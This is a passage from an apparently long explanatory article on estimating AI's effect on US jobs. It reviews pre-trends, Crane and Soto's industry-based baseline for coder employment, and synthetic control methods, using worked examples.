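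Economists call a difference in how two groups were moving before the supposed cause arrived a pre-trend, and this one is large. An analyst who measured from mid-2020 and attributed the whole 30-point fall to AI would be wrong about at least 13 points of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that the exposed occupations were back at their 2018–19 position by about November 2022. If those occupations had only been giving up a temporary gain, the decline should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years.

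The result also holds in a direct check for overhiring in technology. The estimate for young workers was essentially unchanged when the researchers excluded computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they excluded technology firms.

The decline did not speed up after ChatGPT, however. It averaged about 0.45 points a month between mid-2020 and November 2022 (13 points in total) and about 0.40 points a month from then to June 2026 (17 points). The two periods may have different causes that happened to produce similar rates. But a single cause that began before ChatGPT and continued throughout would produce much the same pattern, and the return to the 2018–19 level in November 2022 would then be a coincidence.

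Overhiring also may not explain much of the early gain, which peaked in mid-2020, before the hiring boom. In the first months of the pandemic, hiring fell less and departures fell more in exposed occupations than in others, so the exposed occupations pulled ahead largely because the others did so badly. Much of the early decline in that lead was probably due to the other occupations recovering.

Overhiring could also have hurt young people by leaving fewer openings for them. Almost none of today's 22- to 25-year-olds were recruited for graduate jobs in the boom, since nobody who was 25 in June 2026 was older than 21 in mid-2022. The people who were recruited then are now in their late twenties or older. If they stayed with their employers, and those employers had no need to expand, employment would fall among the youngest workers while holding up among those a few years older. Brynjolfsson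 and colleagues do find the decline concentrated among the youngest. But an employer that overhired in 2021 should have been short of openings mainly in the next few years, and the young workers' shortfall was still growing in the year to June 2026.

### Trouble that began before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) make the opposite timing argument in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. They combined monthly unemployment insurance claims with employment figures to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits. This "unemployment risk" is typically 20% to 80% lower in AI-exposed occupations than in others. The difference widened in 2020 and 2021, when many office workers could work from home. It narrowed sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023–25.

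Risk in the most exposed occupations began to rise several months before ChatGPT's release, then leveled off afterward. An earlier AI product probably doesn't explain the rise. GitHub Copilot, which completes lines of code, became publicly available in June 2022, but it could hardly have affected legal, clerical and architectural workers, whose risk also rose early. Risk since ChatGPT's release has been similar to its pre-pandemic level, which suggests that early 2022 was unusually good and that much of what followed was a return to normal.

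The researchers also used 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles to follow graduates into their first jobs. For each graduating class, they compared its share of new jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations with its share of all new jobs:

job gap = 100 × (share of exposed jobs − share of all jobs) / share of all jobs

If a graduating class takes 10% of all the jobs started in a month but only 8% of the highly exposed ones, its job gap is −20. The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly identical paths. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did worse than earlier classes in the first few months after graduation, and again about a year out. Both were behind before and after ChatGPT's release, and the researchers found little change at the release itself.

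The same classes were also underrepresented in well-paid jobs, whether or not the jobs were exposed to AI. After ChatGPT, the class of 2022 was underrepresented in every salary decile from the fourth up. That looks more like a weak job market for graduates generally than like software taking over particular tasks. Frank and colleagues also find that graduates whose courses covered more AI-exposed skills had slightly shorter job searches after ChatGPT, which would be surprising if employers no longer valued those skills. But the differences are small, and students choose their courses, so these graduates may differ in other ways.

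One gap in their results disappeared when they tracked each class for the same length of time. Graduates entering exposed jobs had always found work faster than their classmates, but in the classes of 2023 and 2024 they appeared to take longer. The job data stop in December 2024, so the researchers had followed the later classes for less time. When they counted only jobs started within a year of graduation for every class, the 2023 graduates entering exposed jobs were again faster than their classmates.

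Frank and colleagues think the early deterioration could plausibly be due to the correction of pandemic hiring, higher interest rates and a 2022 tax change that made software development more expensive. They don't claim to have shown which mattered most. Their evidence is strong against the view that exposed jobs began to deteriorate in November 2022, but weaker against AI having made things worse later. Their claims data end in October 2025 and they observed graduates' first jobs only through 2024, whereas the young workers' shortfall in the payroll records grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

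Researchers on both sides agree that exposed jobs were already losing ground when ChatGPT appeared. They disagree about whether the later losses continue the earlier ones. Frank and colleagues point out that the payroll gap widens steadily with no jump in November 2022, as they would expect if it had started earlier. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply, in effect, that a correction for pandemic overhiring should have ended by now.

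### Fewer workers, and surveys that disagree

Extending the 2005–19 trend also means assuming that the labor force keeps growing as it did then. Total employment grew by an average of 1.4% a year between 2010 and 2019, according to Chapman University. It grew by about 0.4% a year between January 2025 and October 2026, from 158.3 million to 159.3 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Unemployment is still fairly low, so part of the slowdown is probably due to a smaller supply of additional people to hire. Indeed's Hiring Lab projects that the country could have 1.2 million fewer workers by 2040 as the population ages.

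If the workforce had grown half a percentage point a year more slowly since 2019 than the baseline implies, and white-collar workers had kept their usual share of it, the expected number of white-collar jobs would be about 1.1 million lower. That would explain most of the gap without AI or pandemic overhiring.

A baseline built on shares avoids this problem because it makes no assumption about how fast the workforce grows. White-collar industries had about 21% of all jobs in April 2023 and have 20% now. At the earlier share they would have 33.4 million jobs, so the gap is again about 1.5 million. The two estimates agree partly by luck. April 2023 was close to the peak of white-collar employment, so the share at that date includes whatever surplus was left from the boom. An older population also needs more carers, which would lower the office share even if offices had not changed. Still, the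 result makes it hard to attribute the whole gap to a shortage of workers.

Some gaps come from differences between surveys. The government counts jobs by asking employers, and also asks households who is working and in what occupation. Crane and Soto point out that between March 2023 and March 2024, employment grew by 1.2% in the employer survey but only 0.3% in the household survey. That difference would create about 290,000 missing jobs in one year if applied to white-collar employment. The employer figures are more reliable because the government regularly corrects them against comprehensive administrative records, but they don't break jobs down by occupation. Crane and Soto therefore took each occupation's share of employment from the household survey and multiplied it by the employer survey's total. Without that adjustment, they write, employment growth in many occupations would wrongly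 appear to have slowed after the pandemic.

Revisions to the employer survey can be large. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put December employment in professional and business services at 22.52 million, and by April it had cut that figure by 145,000. It also lowered its count of information jobs in July 2025 by 71,000, from the 2.93 million in its *All Employees, Information (USINFO)* (2025). Together these revisions equal about a seventh of the 1.5 million gap. An analyst who compares an old table with a new one could mistake the revisions for job losses.

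The young workers' shortfall is also much smaller in a household survey than in payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared ADP's payroll records with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. In the ADP records, young workers' employment grew 13 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey the gap was 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero. The two sources show similar gaps in finance, information and professional services, at 23 and 21 points. Nearly all the disagreement is in education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs did slightly worse in the ADP records and much better in the survey.

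Part of that disagreement may come from the household survey's weights, which scale its respondents up to the whole population. The Census Bureau revised them for 2024 after improving its estimates of immigration, and advises users to compare rates and percentages rather than totals across years. When the researchers counted respondents without weights, the difference between the most and least exposed occupations rose from 2 points to 5, still well short of 13. The fall in young people's employment in exposed office work is therefore probably real, but the payroll figure is likely too large for the country as a whole.

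## Can the growth of whole industries supply the baseline?

Nearly half of American coders work in the programmer-heavy industries that stalled after 2022, so coder employment could have slowed for that reason alone. An industry-based baseline accounts for this by using the growth an occupation would have had if it had kept its share of each industry's jobs. When banks add 5% to their staff, the baseline is 5% more coders at banks. If banks end up with fewer than that, something other than the growth of banking must explain the difference. Crane and Soto used this baseline to study coders after the release of ChatGPT.

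### Splitting an occupation's growth in two

An occupation grows when the industries that employ it grow, or when those industries come to use more of it. The two parts add up exactly:

growth of the occupation = Σ sᵢ × gᵢ + Σ sᵢ × (cᵢ − gᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the share of the occupation's workers who were in industry i at the start, gᵢ is the growth of the whole industry, and cᵢ is the growth of the occupation within it. Economists call the first sum the between-industry part and the second the within-industry part. The gᵢ terms cancel, so the equation is an identity, like the one for hires and separations.

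Suppose there are 1,000 coders, 600 at software firms and 400 at banks. In a year the software firms grow by 5% and the banks shrink by 1%, while the number of coders rises by 2% at the software firms and falls by 3% at the banks.

| | Software firms | Banks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders at the start | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Coders if the mix of staff had not changed | 630 | 396 | 1,026 |
| Coders at the end | 612 | 388 | 1,000 |
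| Shortfall | 18 | 8 | 26 |

The between-industry part is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × (−1%), or 2.6%. The within-industry part is 0.6 × (2% − 5%) + 0.4 × (−3% + 1%), or −2.6%. There are 1,000 coders at both dates, but the occupation is 26 jobs short of its baseline.

Crane and Soto assume that a shock to an industry, such as weaker demand for its products, changes the number of jobs there but not the mix of occupations. If that holds, only a shock to the occupation itself can produce a within-industry part. They call this a reasonable approximation but did not test it formally. The assumption could easily fail in a slump. A firm short of money might cancel new products but still need to send invoices, and so cut developers before accountants.

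The Bureau of Labor Statistics starts its forecasts from the same idea but doesn't hold the mix of occupations fixed. According to its handbook *Employment Projections*, it projects employment by industry, then uses a matrix of occupations and industries to derive the number of jobs in each occupation. It also lists the occupations whose share it expects to change, such as advertising and promotions managers, whose share it expects to fall.

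AI can also change the size of an industry, and this method includes that change in the baseline. If AI makes software cheaper and software firms expand to meet the extra demand, the baseline rises. If chatbots ruin a homework-help company, the baseline falls, and the coders it dismissed don't appear in the shortfall. Narayanan and Kapoor call Crane and Soto's baseline a "no-AI counterfactual", but that goes too far, because the shortfall measures only how far employers changed their mix of staff.

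### The slowdown in coder employment

Crane and Soto identified coders using O*NET, a Department of Labor database that rates the importance of programming to each occupation from 1 to 5. They set the cutoff at 2.76. The resulting group ranges from computer programmers (4.75) to physicists and web developers (about 2.8) and makes up about 3.7% of employment. O*NET has no rating for software developers, the largest occupation in the group, and an estimate from their official task list was only 2.28. Crane and Soto included them despite that estimate after examining how developers described their duties in a census survey.

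They chose coders because coders were early and heavy users of AI. Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for more than a third of queries in Anthropic's data on its chatbot Claude, but only 3.4% of the workforce. Choosing coders also avoids a problem with exposure indices. Crane and Soto compared two leading indices and found that they overlapped on only about half of the workers in the most exposed fifth, but both put more than 98% of coders there.

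Using monthly household survey data from 2015 to January 2026, they fitted this equation:

log(coders) = α + β₁P + β₂t + β₃Pt

Here t is time and P is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on. β₂ is the growth rate before ChatGPT and β₃ is the change in that rate afterward. Coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and about 1% a year afterward, a drop of 3.9 points.

Crane and Soto then fitted the same equation to the gap between coder employment and the industry-based baseline. Coder employment fell behind the baseline by 1.0% a year before ChatGPT and by 4.2% a year afterward. The difference, 3.2 points a year, is the study's main estimate, which they convert into roughly 500,000 missing jobs over three years.

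The Decoder's *US programmer job growth nearly halved since ChatGPT launched, Fed study finds* reports that programmer employment after the adjustment "is still falling by about three percentage points a year". This figure is easy to misread, because the number of coders rose throughout and fell only relative to the baseline.

The shortfall also appears outside the programmer-heavy industries, where it is an estimated 3.0 points a year. A slump in the technology industry can't directly explain the shortfall there.

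Crane and Soto also ran a placebo test, which repeats an analysis on a group that the cause should not affect. They used the fifth of jobs least exposed to AI. Growth in these jobs relative to their baseline changed by a statistically insignificant 0.3 points after ChatGPT's release. When they left out 2022 and 2023, however, it worsened by about 1 point, which was significant. Something other than AI may therefore have caused part of the coders' shortfall too, though probably not most of it, since leaving out those years also raised the estimate for coders to 4.4 points.

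### On trend and short of the baseline

Crane and Soto also drew a straight line through coder employment in 2016–19 and extended it. Employment was back on that line by late 2022 and is still fairly close to it, though far below the industry-based baseline.

An occupation can keep to its own trend and still fall short of its baseline, because the trend is based on the occupation's past growth and the baseline on the current growth of its industries. Suppose an occupation of 1,000 has always added 40 jobs a year, and its industries now grow by 7%. If it adds another 40 jobs, it is on its trend but 30 jobs short of its baseline of 70. Its employers have grown faster than before but used the occupation less relative to their size, and the two changes have offset each other.

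For coders, the baseline grows much faster than the old trend. Adding Crane and Soto's two sets of estimates together gives baseline growth of about 5.8% a year before ChatGPT and 5.2% after. Coders were already losing ground to the baseline before AI could have mattered, so the old trend includes that yearly shortfall. The agreement with the trend is weaker in programmer-heavy industries, where the number of coders has been flat since late 2022.

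A baseline that rises by more than 5% a year looks too steep for a period when private employment grew by less than 1% a year and programmer-heavy industries shrank. Some of the difference arises because Crane and Soto left out coders when they measured each industry's growth. Suppose a firm with 600 coders and 900 other staff dismisses 20 coders. Its total staff falls by 1.3%, so a baseline built on the total falls to 592 coders, and the shortfall is only 12. If coders are left out, the baseline stays at 600 and the shortfall is 20, which is correct. But if the firm replaces those 20 coders with 20 other people, its other staff grow by 2.2%, the baseline rises to 613, and the shortfall becomes 33.

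Counting everyone reduces the main estimate from 3.2 points a year to 2.2. It also reverses the earlier drift, with coders gaining about 1.8% a year on their industries before ChatGPT and losing 0.5% a year afterward. By this measure, employers mostly stopped increasing the share of coders in their workforces, which is a milder change than replacing coders with software.

Sampling error probably makes the baseline even steeper. The household survey reaches few people in a small industry, so the industry's measured size fluctuates. An industry that measures 100, then 80, then 100 again shows a fall of 20% and a rise of 25%. Averaging such percentages across many industries tends to produce growth where there was none. When Crane and Soto merged every industry with fewer than 50 respondents a month into a broader group, the 1.0% drift before ChatGPT disappeared, while the main estimate hardly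 changed, at 3.1 points.

The same problem is larger in the low-exposure jobs, which fell behind their baseline by nearly 4% a year even before ChatGPT. The size of the gap on any given date is therefore unreliable. The change in the gap's growth rate after November 2022 is better evidence if the baseline's error was about the same before and after, as the placebo test mostly suggests.

The employer survey allows a rough check. It shows programmer-heavy industries growing 3.8% a year before the pandemic and shrinking 1.0% a year after ChatGPT. If the other half or so of coders work in industries that grew like the private economy as a whole, average growth across coders' industries slowed from about 2.6% a year to zero. That accounts for 2.6 of the 3.9 points by which coder growth slowed and leaves 1.3 for changes in the mix. But the check combines two surveys. If the household survey overstates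 growth in these industries, it may also overstate recent growth in coders, which would make 1.3 too low. A shortfall of one to three points a year seems a fair reading.

### Who counts as a coder

The estimates also depend on where the cutoff falls. Crane and Soto repeated the test with larger and smaller groups of coders, and without software developers:

| Group | Yearly growth relative to baseline before ChatGPT | Change afterward, in points |
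|---|---|---|
| Main definition | −1.0% | −3.2 |
| A quarter smaller | 0.0% | −2.8 |
| Half the size | −1.7% | −1.2* |
| A quarter larger | −1.8% | −1.9* |
| Twice the size | −2.2% | −1.8* |
| Without software developers | −1.4% | −4.2 |

An asterisk marks a change that is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Crane and Soto treat the results as support for their method because nearly all the estimates stay negative, and say they didn't expect the findings to survive every change of definition. Their expectation is reasonable for the larger groups, because adding people who do little programming should dilute an effect on programmers.

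It is less convincing for the smaller groups. A higher cutoff leaves only the occupations that depend most on programming, mainly programmers, software developers and the people who run networks and databases. If AI coding tools caused the shortfall, it should be at least as large in this group, but it shrinks to 1.2 points. When Crane and Soto left out 2022 and 2023, the group did better relative to its baseline after ChatGPT than before. Estimates for smaller groups are noisier, but the pattern is still evidence against the simple explanation that software is writing code in place of programmers.

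Software developers seem to have done better than other coders. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, reports that their number has grown by more than 400,000 since ChatGPT's release, or about 5% a year, to a record 2.5 million in February 2026. Crane and Soto's whole group of coders, about 5.7 million people in late 2022, grew by only about 1% a year, or some 190,000 jobs. If both figures are right, the number of other coders must have fallen by about 200,000. Some of them may have only changed titles, since the title "computer programmer" has been in decline for decades.

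Bessen argues that AI has lowered the cost of software and that customers have responded by buying much more of it. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0% a year from 2022 to 2025, although the second period is short. A record number of developers doesn't rule out a shortfall. If software output would have grown just as fast without AI, the extra productivity reduced job growth by about two percentage points a year, even though the total kept rising. If output grew so fast because of AI, there may be no shortfall of developers.

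Narayanan and Kapoor fairly object that Crane and Soto's group is much broader than coding. They also suggest that the method misses coders who now work for themselves, but that is doubtful because the household survey covers self-employed people too.

### When did the gap open?

The gap between coders and their baseline does not widen noticeably until mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Crane and Soto find this delay plausible, since employers would have needed time to watch the models improve before changing their hiring. Their estimate falls to 2.3 points a year when the data end in 2024, although that version uses slightly different industry codes.

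A formal test gives different dates. The Bai-Perron test, which looks for points where a series changes behavior without being given dates to check, found breaks in the coder gap in October 2017, in March 2020, when the pandemic began, and in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release. The June 2022 break might reflect employers reacting to earlier coding tools, such as GitHub Copilot, but Crane and Soto think the test more likely combined the end of the pandemic disruption with the effect of ChatGPT. They have no explanation for October 2017 and suspect sampling noise, which is a reason not to put much weight on June 2022 either. The same noise affects the mid-2024 date, which comes from looking at a chart.

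Job postings suggest an earlier start. Indeed's postings for software developers fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023, well before the gap became obvious, and were mostly flat from 2024. Employment could have followed with a delay, but the fall in postings also fits higher interest rates, the end of the pandemic boom and a tax change in 2022.

Even a correct date would not show that AI was doing coders' work, because employers may have stopped hiring in the expectation that it soon would. Crane and Soto found no break in coders' average wages in 2022. One might expect a break if demand for coders had dropped sharply, though an aging workforce could hide a fall in pay for any given job.

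*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a later Federal Reserve review by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), describes AI's effects on the labor market so far as "small and somewhat mixed". It reports some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, which is consistent with a shortfall of coders.

### Older occupations as a test

Crane and Soto also applied the method to census data from 1980 to 2012, choosing occupations whose histories economists already understood. Besides bank tellers, they looked at bookkeepers and telephone operators. Computers and automatic equipment took over their routine work, and employment in both occupations fell far below the industry-based baselines, as expected if the method works.

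The method also captured declines that came from the industry. The number of textile sewing machine operators fell steadily as imports displaced American production, and the baseline fell with it, so only a small part of the decline was specific to the occupation. The number of petroleum and mining engineers fell with domestic oil production and recovered when shale drilling became profitable, and the baseline followed most of both movements. In contrast, the numbers of paralegals and programmers of computer-controlled machine tools grew much faster than their industries.

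These results are sensible, but Crane and Soto picked the cases, and large changes over three decades are easier to detect than changes of a few points a year over three years. The case of data entry keyers also shows a limit of the method. Their employment grew quickly at first, then fell well below its baseline from the 1990s. Crane and Soto suggest the internet and offshoring as possible causes. The companies that used keyers mostly stayed in the United States and sent only certain jobs abroad, so a job moved overseas would have produced the same shortfall as a job done by a computer.

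## When can synthetic control build the missing comparison?

Crane and Soto took their baseline from the industries that employ coders. With synthetic control, an analyst instead combines occupations, regions or countries that the cause did not reach, in whatever proportions best reproduce the history of the affected one. If the combination tracked that history closely for years, the analyst uses it as the baseline for what came next.

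*Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) uses the method to estimate the effect of Proposition 99, a California program that raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack from January 1989 and paid for anti-smoking campaigns. The rest of the country was a poor baseline because annual cigarette sales in 1988 averaged 114 packs a person in the other states studied and 90 in California, where sales had also been falling faster.

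The donor pool for California, the set of unaffected states from which the comparison was built, excluded four states that had started large anti-smoking programs by 2000, seven that had raised cigarette taxes by 50 cents or more, and the District of Columbia. Of the 38 states left, a mixture of 33% Utah, 23% Nevada, 20% Montana, 16% Colorado and 7% Connecticut closely matched California's cigarette sales from 1970 to 1988, and the other 33 states got no weight. After 1988 sales fell much faster in California than in the mixture, and by 2000 annual sales were about 26 packs per person lower in California.

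### Choosing the weights

Let yₜ be the affected unit's figure in year t and dⱼₜ the figure for donor j. The analyst looks for the weights wⱼ that make this total as small as possible:

Σₜ (yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼ × dⱼₜ)², with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

The years t run only up to the arrival of the cause. For each of them, the analyst subtracts the weighted average of the donors from the affected unit's figure and squares the difference, then adds up the squares. No donor can have a negative weight, and the weights must add up to 100%. For later years, the same weights give the estimated effect:

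gap in year t = yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼ × dⱼₜ

Analysts often match on other characteristics as well. Abadie and his co-authors included cigarette prices, incomes, beer sales and the share of people aged 15 to 24, and gave more influence to the characteristics that best predicted cigarette sales. Researchers choose the weights without using the later figures. Abadie (2021) points out in *Using Synthetic Controls* that they can therefore publish the weights before seeing the results, which makes it harder to pick a comparison that gives a convenient answer.

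Suppose employment of insurance underwriters grew 4% a year until AI arrived. The donor pool contains electricians, whose employment grew 6% a year, and bus drivers, whose employment grew 2%. If electricians get weight w and bus drivers get 1 − w, the mixture grew 6w + 2(1 − w) percent a year, which equals 4% when w is one half.

| | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 6% | 3% |
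| Bus drivers | 2% | 1% |
| Half of each (the baseline) | 4% | 2% |
| Underwriters | 4% | 0% |

The gap is 2 percentage points a year. Starting with 100,000 underwriters, that is 2,000 missing jobs after one year and about 6,100 after three. An analyst who had extended the old 4% trend would have reported 4,000 missing jobs in the first year, because they would have included the slowdown that electricians and bus drivers also went through.

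Different mixtures of donors can match the past equally well but give different gaps. Suppose librarians in the example had also grown by 4% a year, and kept growing at 4% afterward. Librarians alone would match the underwriters' past perfectly, and so would many mixtures of all three donors. With librarians as the baseline, the gap is 4 points instead of 2. Real employment goes up and down from year to year, so fewer mixtures will fit a long history. Abadie also advises analysts to keep only donors that individually resemble the affected unit.

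### Running the method on the donors

A gap of 26 packs could still be the kind of thing that turns up by chance. To check, Abadie and colleagues pretended in turn that each of the 38 donor states had passed Proposition 99. They built a synthetic version of each state and measured how far the real one departed from it. Because the method fits some states badly, they divided each state's average squared gap after 1988 by its average squared gap before. The ratio was about 130 for California, and no other state had one as large. The chance of drawing the state with the largest ratio at random from 39 is 1 in 39, or 2.6%. In general, with J donors:

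p = (number of units whose ratio is at least as large as the affected unit's) / (J + 1)

The affected unit counts as one of these, so p is always at least 1/(J + 1). With only electricians and bus drivers as donors, p would be at least a third, however badly the underwriters did. Reaching the usual 5% level takes at least 19 donors.

Another check is to pretend that the event happened earlier than it did. In a study of German reunification, Abadie and his co-authors built a synthetic West Germany out of Austria, the United States, Japan, Switzerland and the Netherlands. When they pretended that reunification had happened in 1980, the synthetic country's income per person still tracked West Germany's until a gap appeared around 1990. Someone studying AI could pretend that ChatGPT came out in 2018. If a gap opened before late 2022, something other than ChatGPT must have caused it.

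### When the occupation outgrew every donor

A weighted average can't be higher than the highest number that goes into it. New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales per person in the donor pool in every year before 1989, so no weighted average of the other states could match them. Its synthetic version was typically off by nearly 60 packs per person a year, compared with less than 2 for California.

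Suppose the underwriters had grown by 8% a year. The closest match gives electricians all the weight, which still leaves the baseline 2 percentage points too low in every past year. If underwriters and electricians both grow by 3% afterward, the measured gap is zero, even though the underwriters have lost their 2-point lead. Whether AI caused that loss depends on whether the lead would otherwise have lasted, and the weights can't be used to determine that.

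An analyst could drop the rule against negative weights. Counting electricians at 150% and bus drivers at −50% gives exactly 8% for the past (9 − 1) and a baseline of 4% afterward (4.5 − 0.5). The fit looks perfect, but it assumes underwriters behave like an exaggerated version of electricians, and no occupation in the data ever behaved that way. Ordinary regression does something similar, less visibly. In the German case, it gave Greece and Portugal negative weights.

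When a unit is extreme in its level, as New Hampshire was, Abadie suggests matching on changes or growth rates instead. That wouldn't help much with coders, whose growth rate was also extreme before ChatGPT. Some health care occupations grew as fast, but largely because the population was aging, so there's little reason to expect their growth to indicate how many programmers employers would have wanted in 2025. Abadie recommends against using the method when no combination of donors gives a credible match.

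### Finding donors that AI has not touched

California's anti-smoking program began on a known date, and 38 other states without one could serve as the comparison. Abadie and his co-authors ended their study in 2000 because by about then many other states were adopting anti-smoking measures. An earlier study had compared California with the rest of the country, including states that had passed similar laws, and estimated that the program cut smoking in 1997 by about 14 packs a person. Abadie and his co-authors estimated 24, and they think the other states' laws explain part of the difference. But their own result held up when they added back the states they had excluded, so including affected comparison states doesn't always change the estimate much.

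AI may affect nearly every donor to some degree. Suppose that without AI the number of electricians would have grown by 4% instead of 3%, and the number of bus drivers by 2% instead of 1%. The correct baseline is then 3%, and the underwriters' shortfall is 3 points a year, not the 2 that the method finds. The measured gap can also be too large if AI makes the donors grow faster, for example because graduates who can't find office work train as electricians, or because insurers use the money they save on underwriters to hire other staff.

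An analyst could build the comparison from only the occupations with the lowest exposure scores, but these are unlikely to show what office employment would have done without AI. They are mostly jobs that nobody can do from home, so their workers went through lockdowns and the spread of remote work quite differently from office workers. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025), a study of British job advertisements, found a correlation of 0.82 between an occupation's exposure to generative AI and how easily people can do it remotely. It also found that advertisements for exposed jobs were already moving differently before ChatGPT.

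Countries and regions are not much easier to use, since ChatGPT became available in most of them at once. Italy was briefly an exception, because its regulator had the service blocked for about four weeks in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied more than 8,000 professional users of the coding site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. They found that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky also applied synthetic control to Google searches and to use of Tor, software that can get around blocks, and found a significant increase in attempts to evade the ban. But four weeks is too short for a change in hiring to show.

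An online petition site also introduced an AI writing tool in some countries before others. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) describes a synthetic control built from English-language petitions in Australia, India and New Zealand. Petitions in the countries with the tool became longer and more varied in vocabulary than the synthetic control, but did worse on the measures of success. With only three donor countries, the placebo test could not have produced a p-value below 0.25. The researchers used the method to check a difference-in-differences analysis, which is reasonable with so few donors. AI has rarely been available to employers in some countries but not others for long enough to allow a similar study of jobs.

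### Dates, lockdowns and interest rates

AI also has no single starting date. GitHub Copilot came out a few months before ChatGPT, while the coders' gap became obvious only in mid-2024. In principle, choosing a date that is too early does little harm, because synthetic control estimates a separate gap for each period and the early gaps can be close to zero. Choosing one that is too late is worse, because if AI had already slowed hiring during the matching period, the analyst would choose donors that reproduce the slowdown, and the baseline would include part of AI's effect. In this case, however, an early date puts more of the end of the pandemic boom and the rise in interest rates into the period the analyst is trying to explain.

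Any long matching period that ends in 2022 includes the disruption of the pandemic. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) reports roughly 1,200 to 1,400 British public-sector vacancies a month in April and May 2020, compared with 2,900 to 3,300 in the surrounding months. Weights fitted to such a period will favor donors with a similar lockdown, even if they would respond differently from the treated unit to other shocks. If the analyst stops matching in February 2020 to avoid this, the gap in 2026 includes the effects of everything that has happened since.

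Interest rates raise a more general problem. Abadie and his co-authors justify synthetic control with a model in which growth, or any other outcome, has several parts. Leaving out the characteristics that researchers can measure, it is:

growth of occupation j in year t = δₜ + λₜ × μⱼ + εⱼₜ

Here δₜ is whatever affects all occupations equally, λₜ is a force such as interest rates, μⱼ is how strongly occupation j responds to it, and εⱼₜ is noise. Difference-in-differences requires parallel trends, meaning that the groups would have changed alike without the cause. In this model, that holds if λ never changes, whereas synthetic control allows λ to change. If the mixture responded to interest rates more weakly than the affected occupation, the two would have moved apart whenever rates moved, and the analyst would have seen a poor fit.

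This only works if rates moved enough during the matching period. Suppose they hardly moved while underwriter employment was growing by 4%, then rose by five points, and each point cuts employment growth by 0.6 points for electricians, 0.2 for bus drivers and 0.8 for underwriters. Growth slows from 6% to 3% for electricians, from 2% to 1% for bus drivers and from 4% to zero for underwriters. These figures match the earlier table, including the 2-point gap, without any AI.

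The Federal Reserve raised rates by a little over two points between 2015 and 2018, so a matching period that covers those years contains some information about how occupations respond. That may not be enough to predict their responses to a much faster increase after 2022. Analysts can match on a measure of sensitivity to interest rates if they have one, or extend the matching period back to earlier increases. But Abadie warns that an occupation's responses may change over a long period, and an insurer probably did not hire in 2005 quite the way it would now.

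### Matching the movement instead of the level

Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences*, combined the two methods. They add a constant when choosing the weights, so the mixture of donors has to move in parallel with the affected unit but can be permanently above or below it. They also give weights to the earlier periods, favoring those that best predict what happened to the donors later, and they spread the weight across more donors. The estimated effect is:

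effect = (ȳ after − ȳ before) − Σⱼ wⱼ × (d̄ⱼ after − d̄ⱼ before)

The bars mark averages, and the "before" averages use the period weights. Suppose underwriters' unemployment rate rises from 4.0% to 4.5%, while the rate for the mixture of donors rises from 6.0% to 6.4%. The effect is 0.5 − 0.4, or 0.1 percentage points. Ordinary synthetic control could not match the 4.0% rate if every donor's rate were above 5%.

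The choice of method can change the estimate a great deal. In a 2020 draft of the article, Arkhangelsky and colleagues estimated the average effect of California's program over twelve years. Difference-in-differences gave a fall of 27.4 packs a person, synthetic control 19.8 and the combined method 13.4. They consider the combined estimate the most credible because the trends before the program were plainly not parallel. The margins of error are wide, though, with a standard error of 7.6 packs even for the combined method.

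In studies of AI, the weights on periods could reduce the influence of the lockdown months, and the constant allows for exposed occupations having always had lower unemployment. The constant can also handle an occupation that outgrew every donor, but only by assuming that its lead would have lasted. If underwriters had grown by 8% and electricians by 6%, assuming a constant lead over electricians would put the later baseline at 5%, which is 3% plus the earlier 2-point lead. Plain synthetic control gave 3%, and negative weights gave 4%. For coders, mean reversion makes a lasting lead doubtful. The combined method also does not correct for donors that AI has affected, or for responses to interest rates that did not appear in the earlier years.

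### An application to American occupations

Researchers have seldom applied either method to AI and employment, probably because clean donors are scarce. Studies of online freelance markets, for example, tend to use difference-in-differences. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) are an exception. In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, they applied the combined method to monthly household survey data from January 2010 to August 2025. They measured an occupation's exposure by the share of its tasks that appeared in people's requests to Anthropic's Claude. They treated every occupation with above-median exposure as affected from the end of November 2022, and built a separate comparison for each from the less exposed occupations.

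In a plain difference-in-differences comparison, exposure to AI appeared to raise unemployment by 1.2 percentage points. But unemployment had clearly moved differently in the exposed and less exposed occupations before ChatGPT, and Chen and colleagues don't regard that estimate as causal. The combined method gave 0.2 points, with the estimates for individual occupations clustered around zero. Most of the 1.2 points very likely arose because less exposed workers' unemployment rises further in bad times and falls further in recoveries. The researchers also estimate that exposure raised earnings by about $89 a week, in 2010 prices.

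The small effect on unemployment is good evidence against a wave of layoffs in exposed occupations, but little evidence about missing hires. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked doesn't count toward any occupation's rate. An office worker who gives up looking or finds work as a bus driver no longer counts as unemployed. The donor pool also includes occupations just below the median exposure, whose workers may use AI nearly as much as those just above it.

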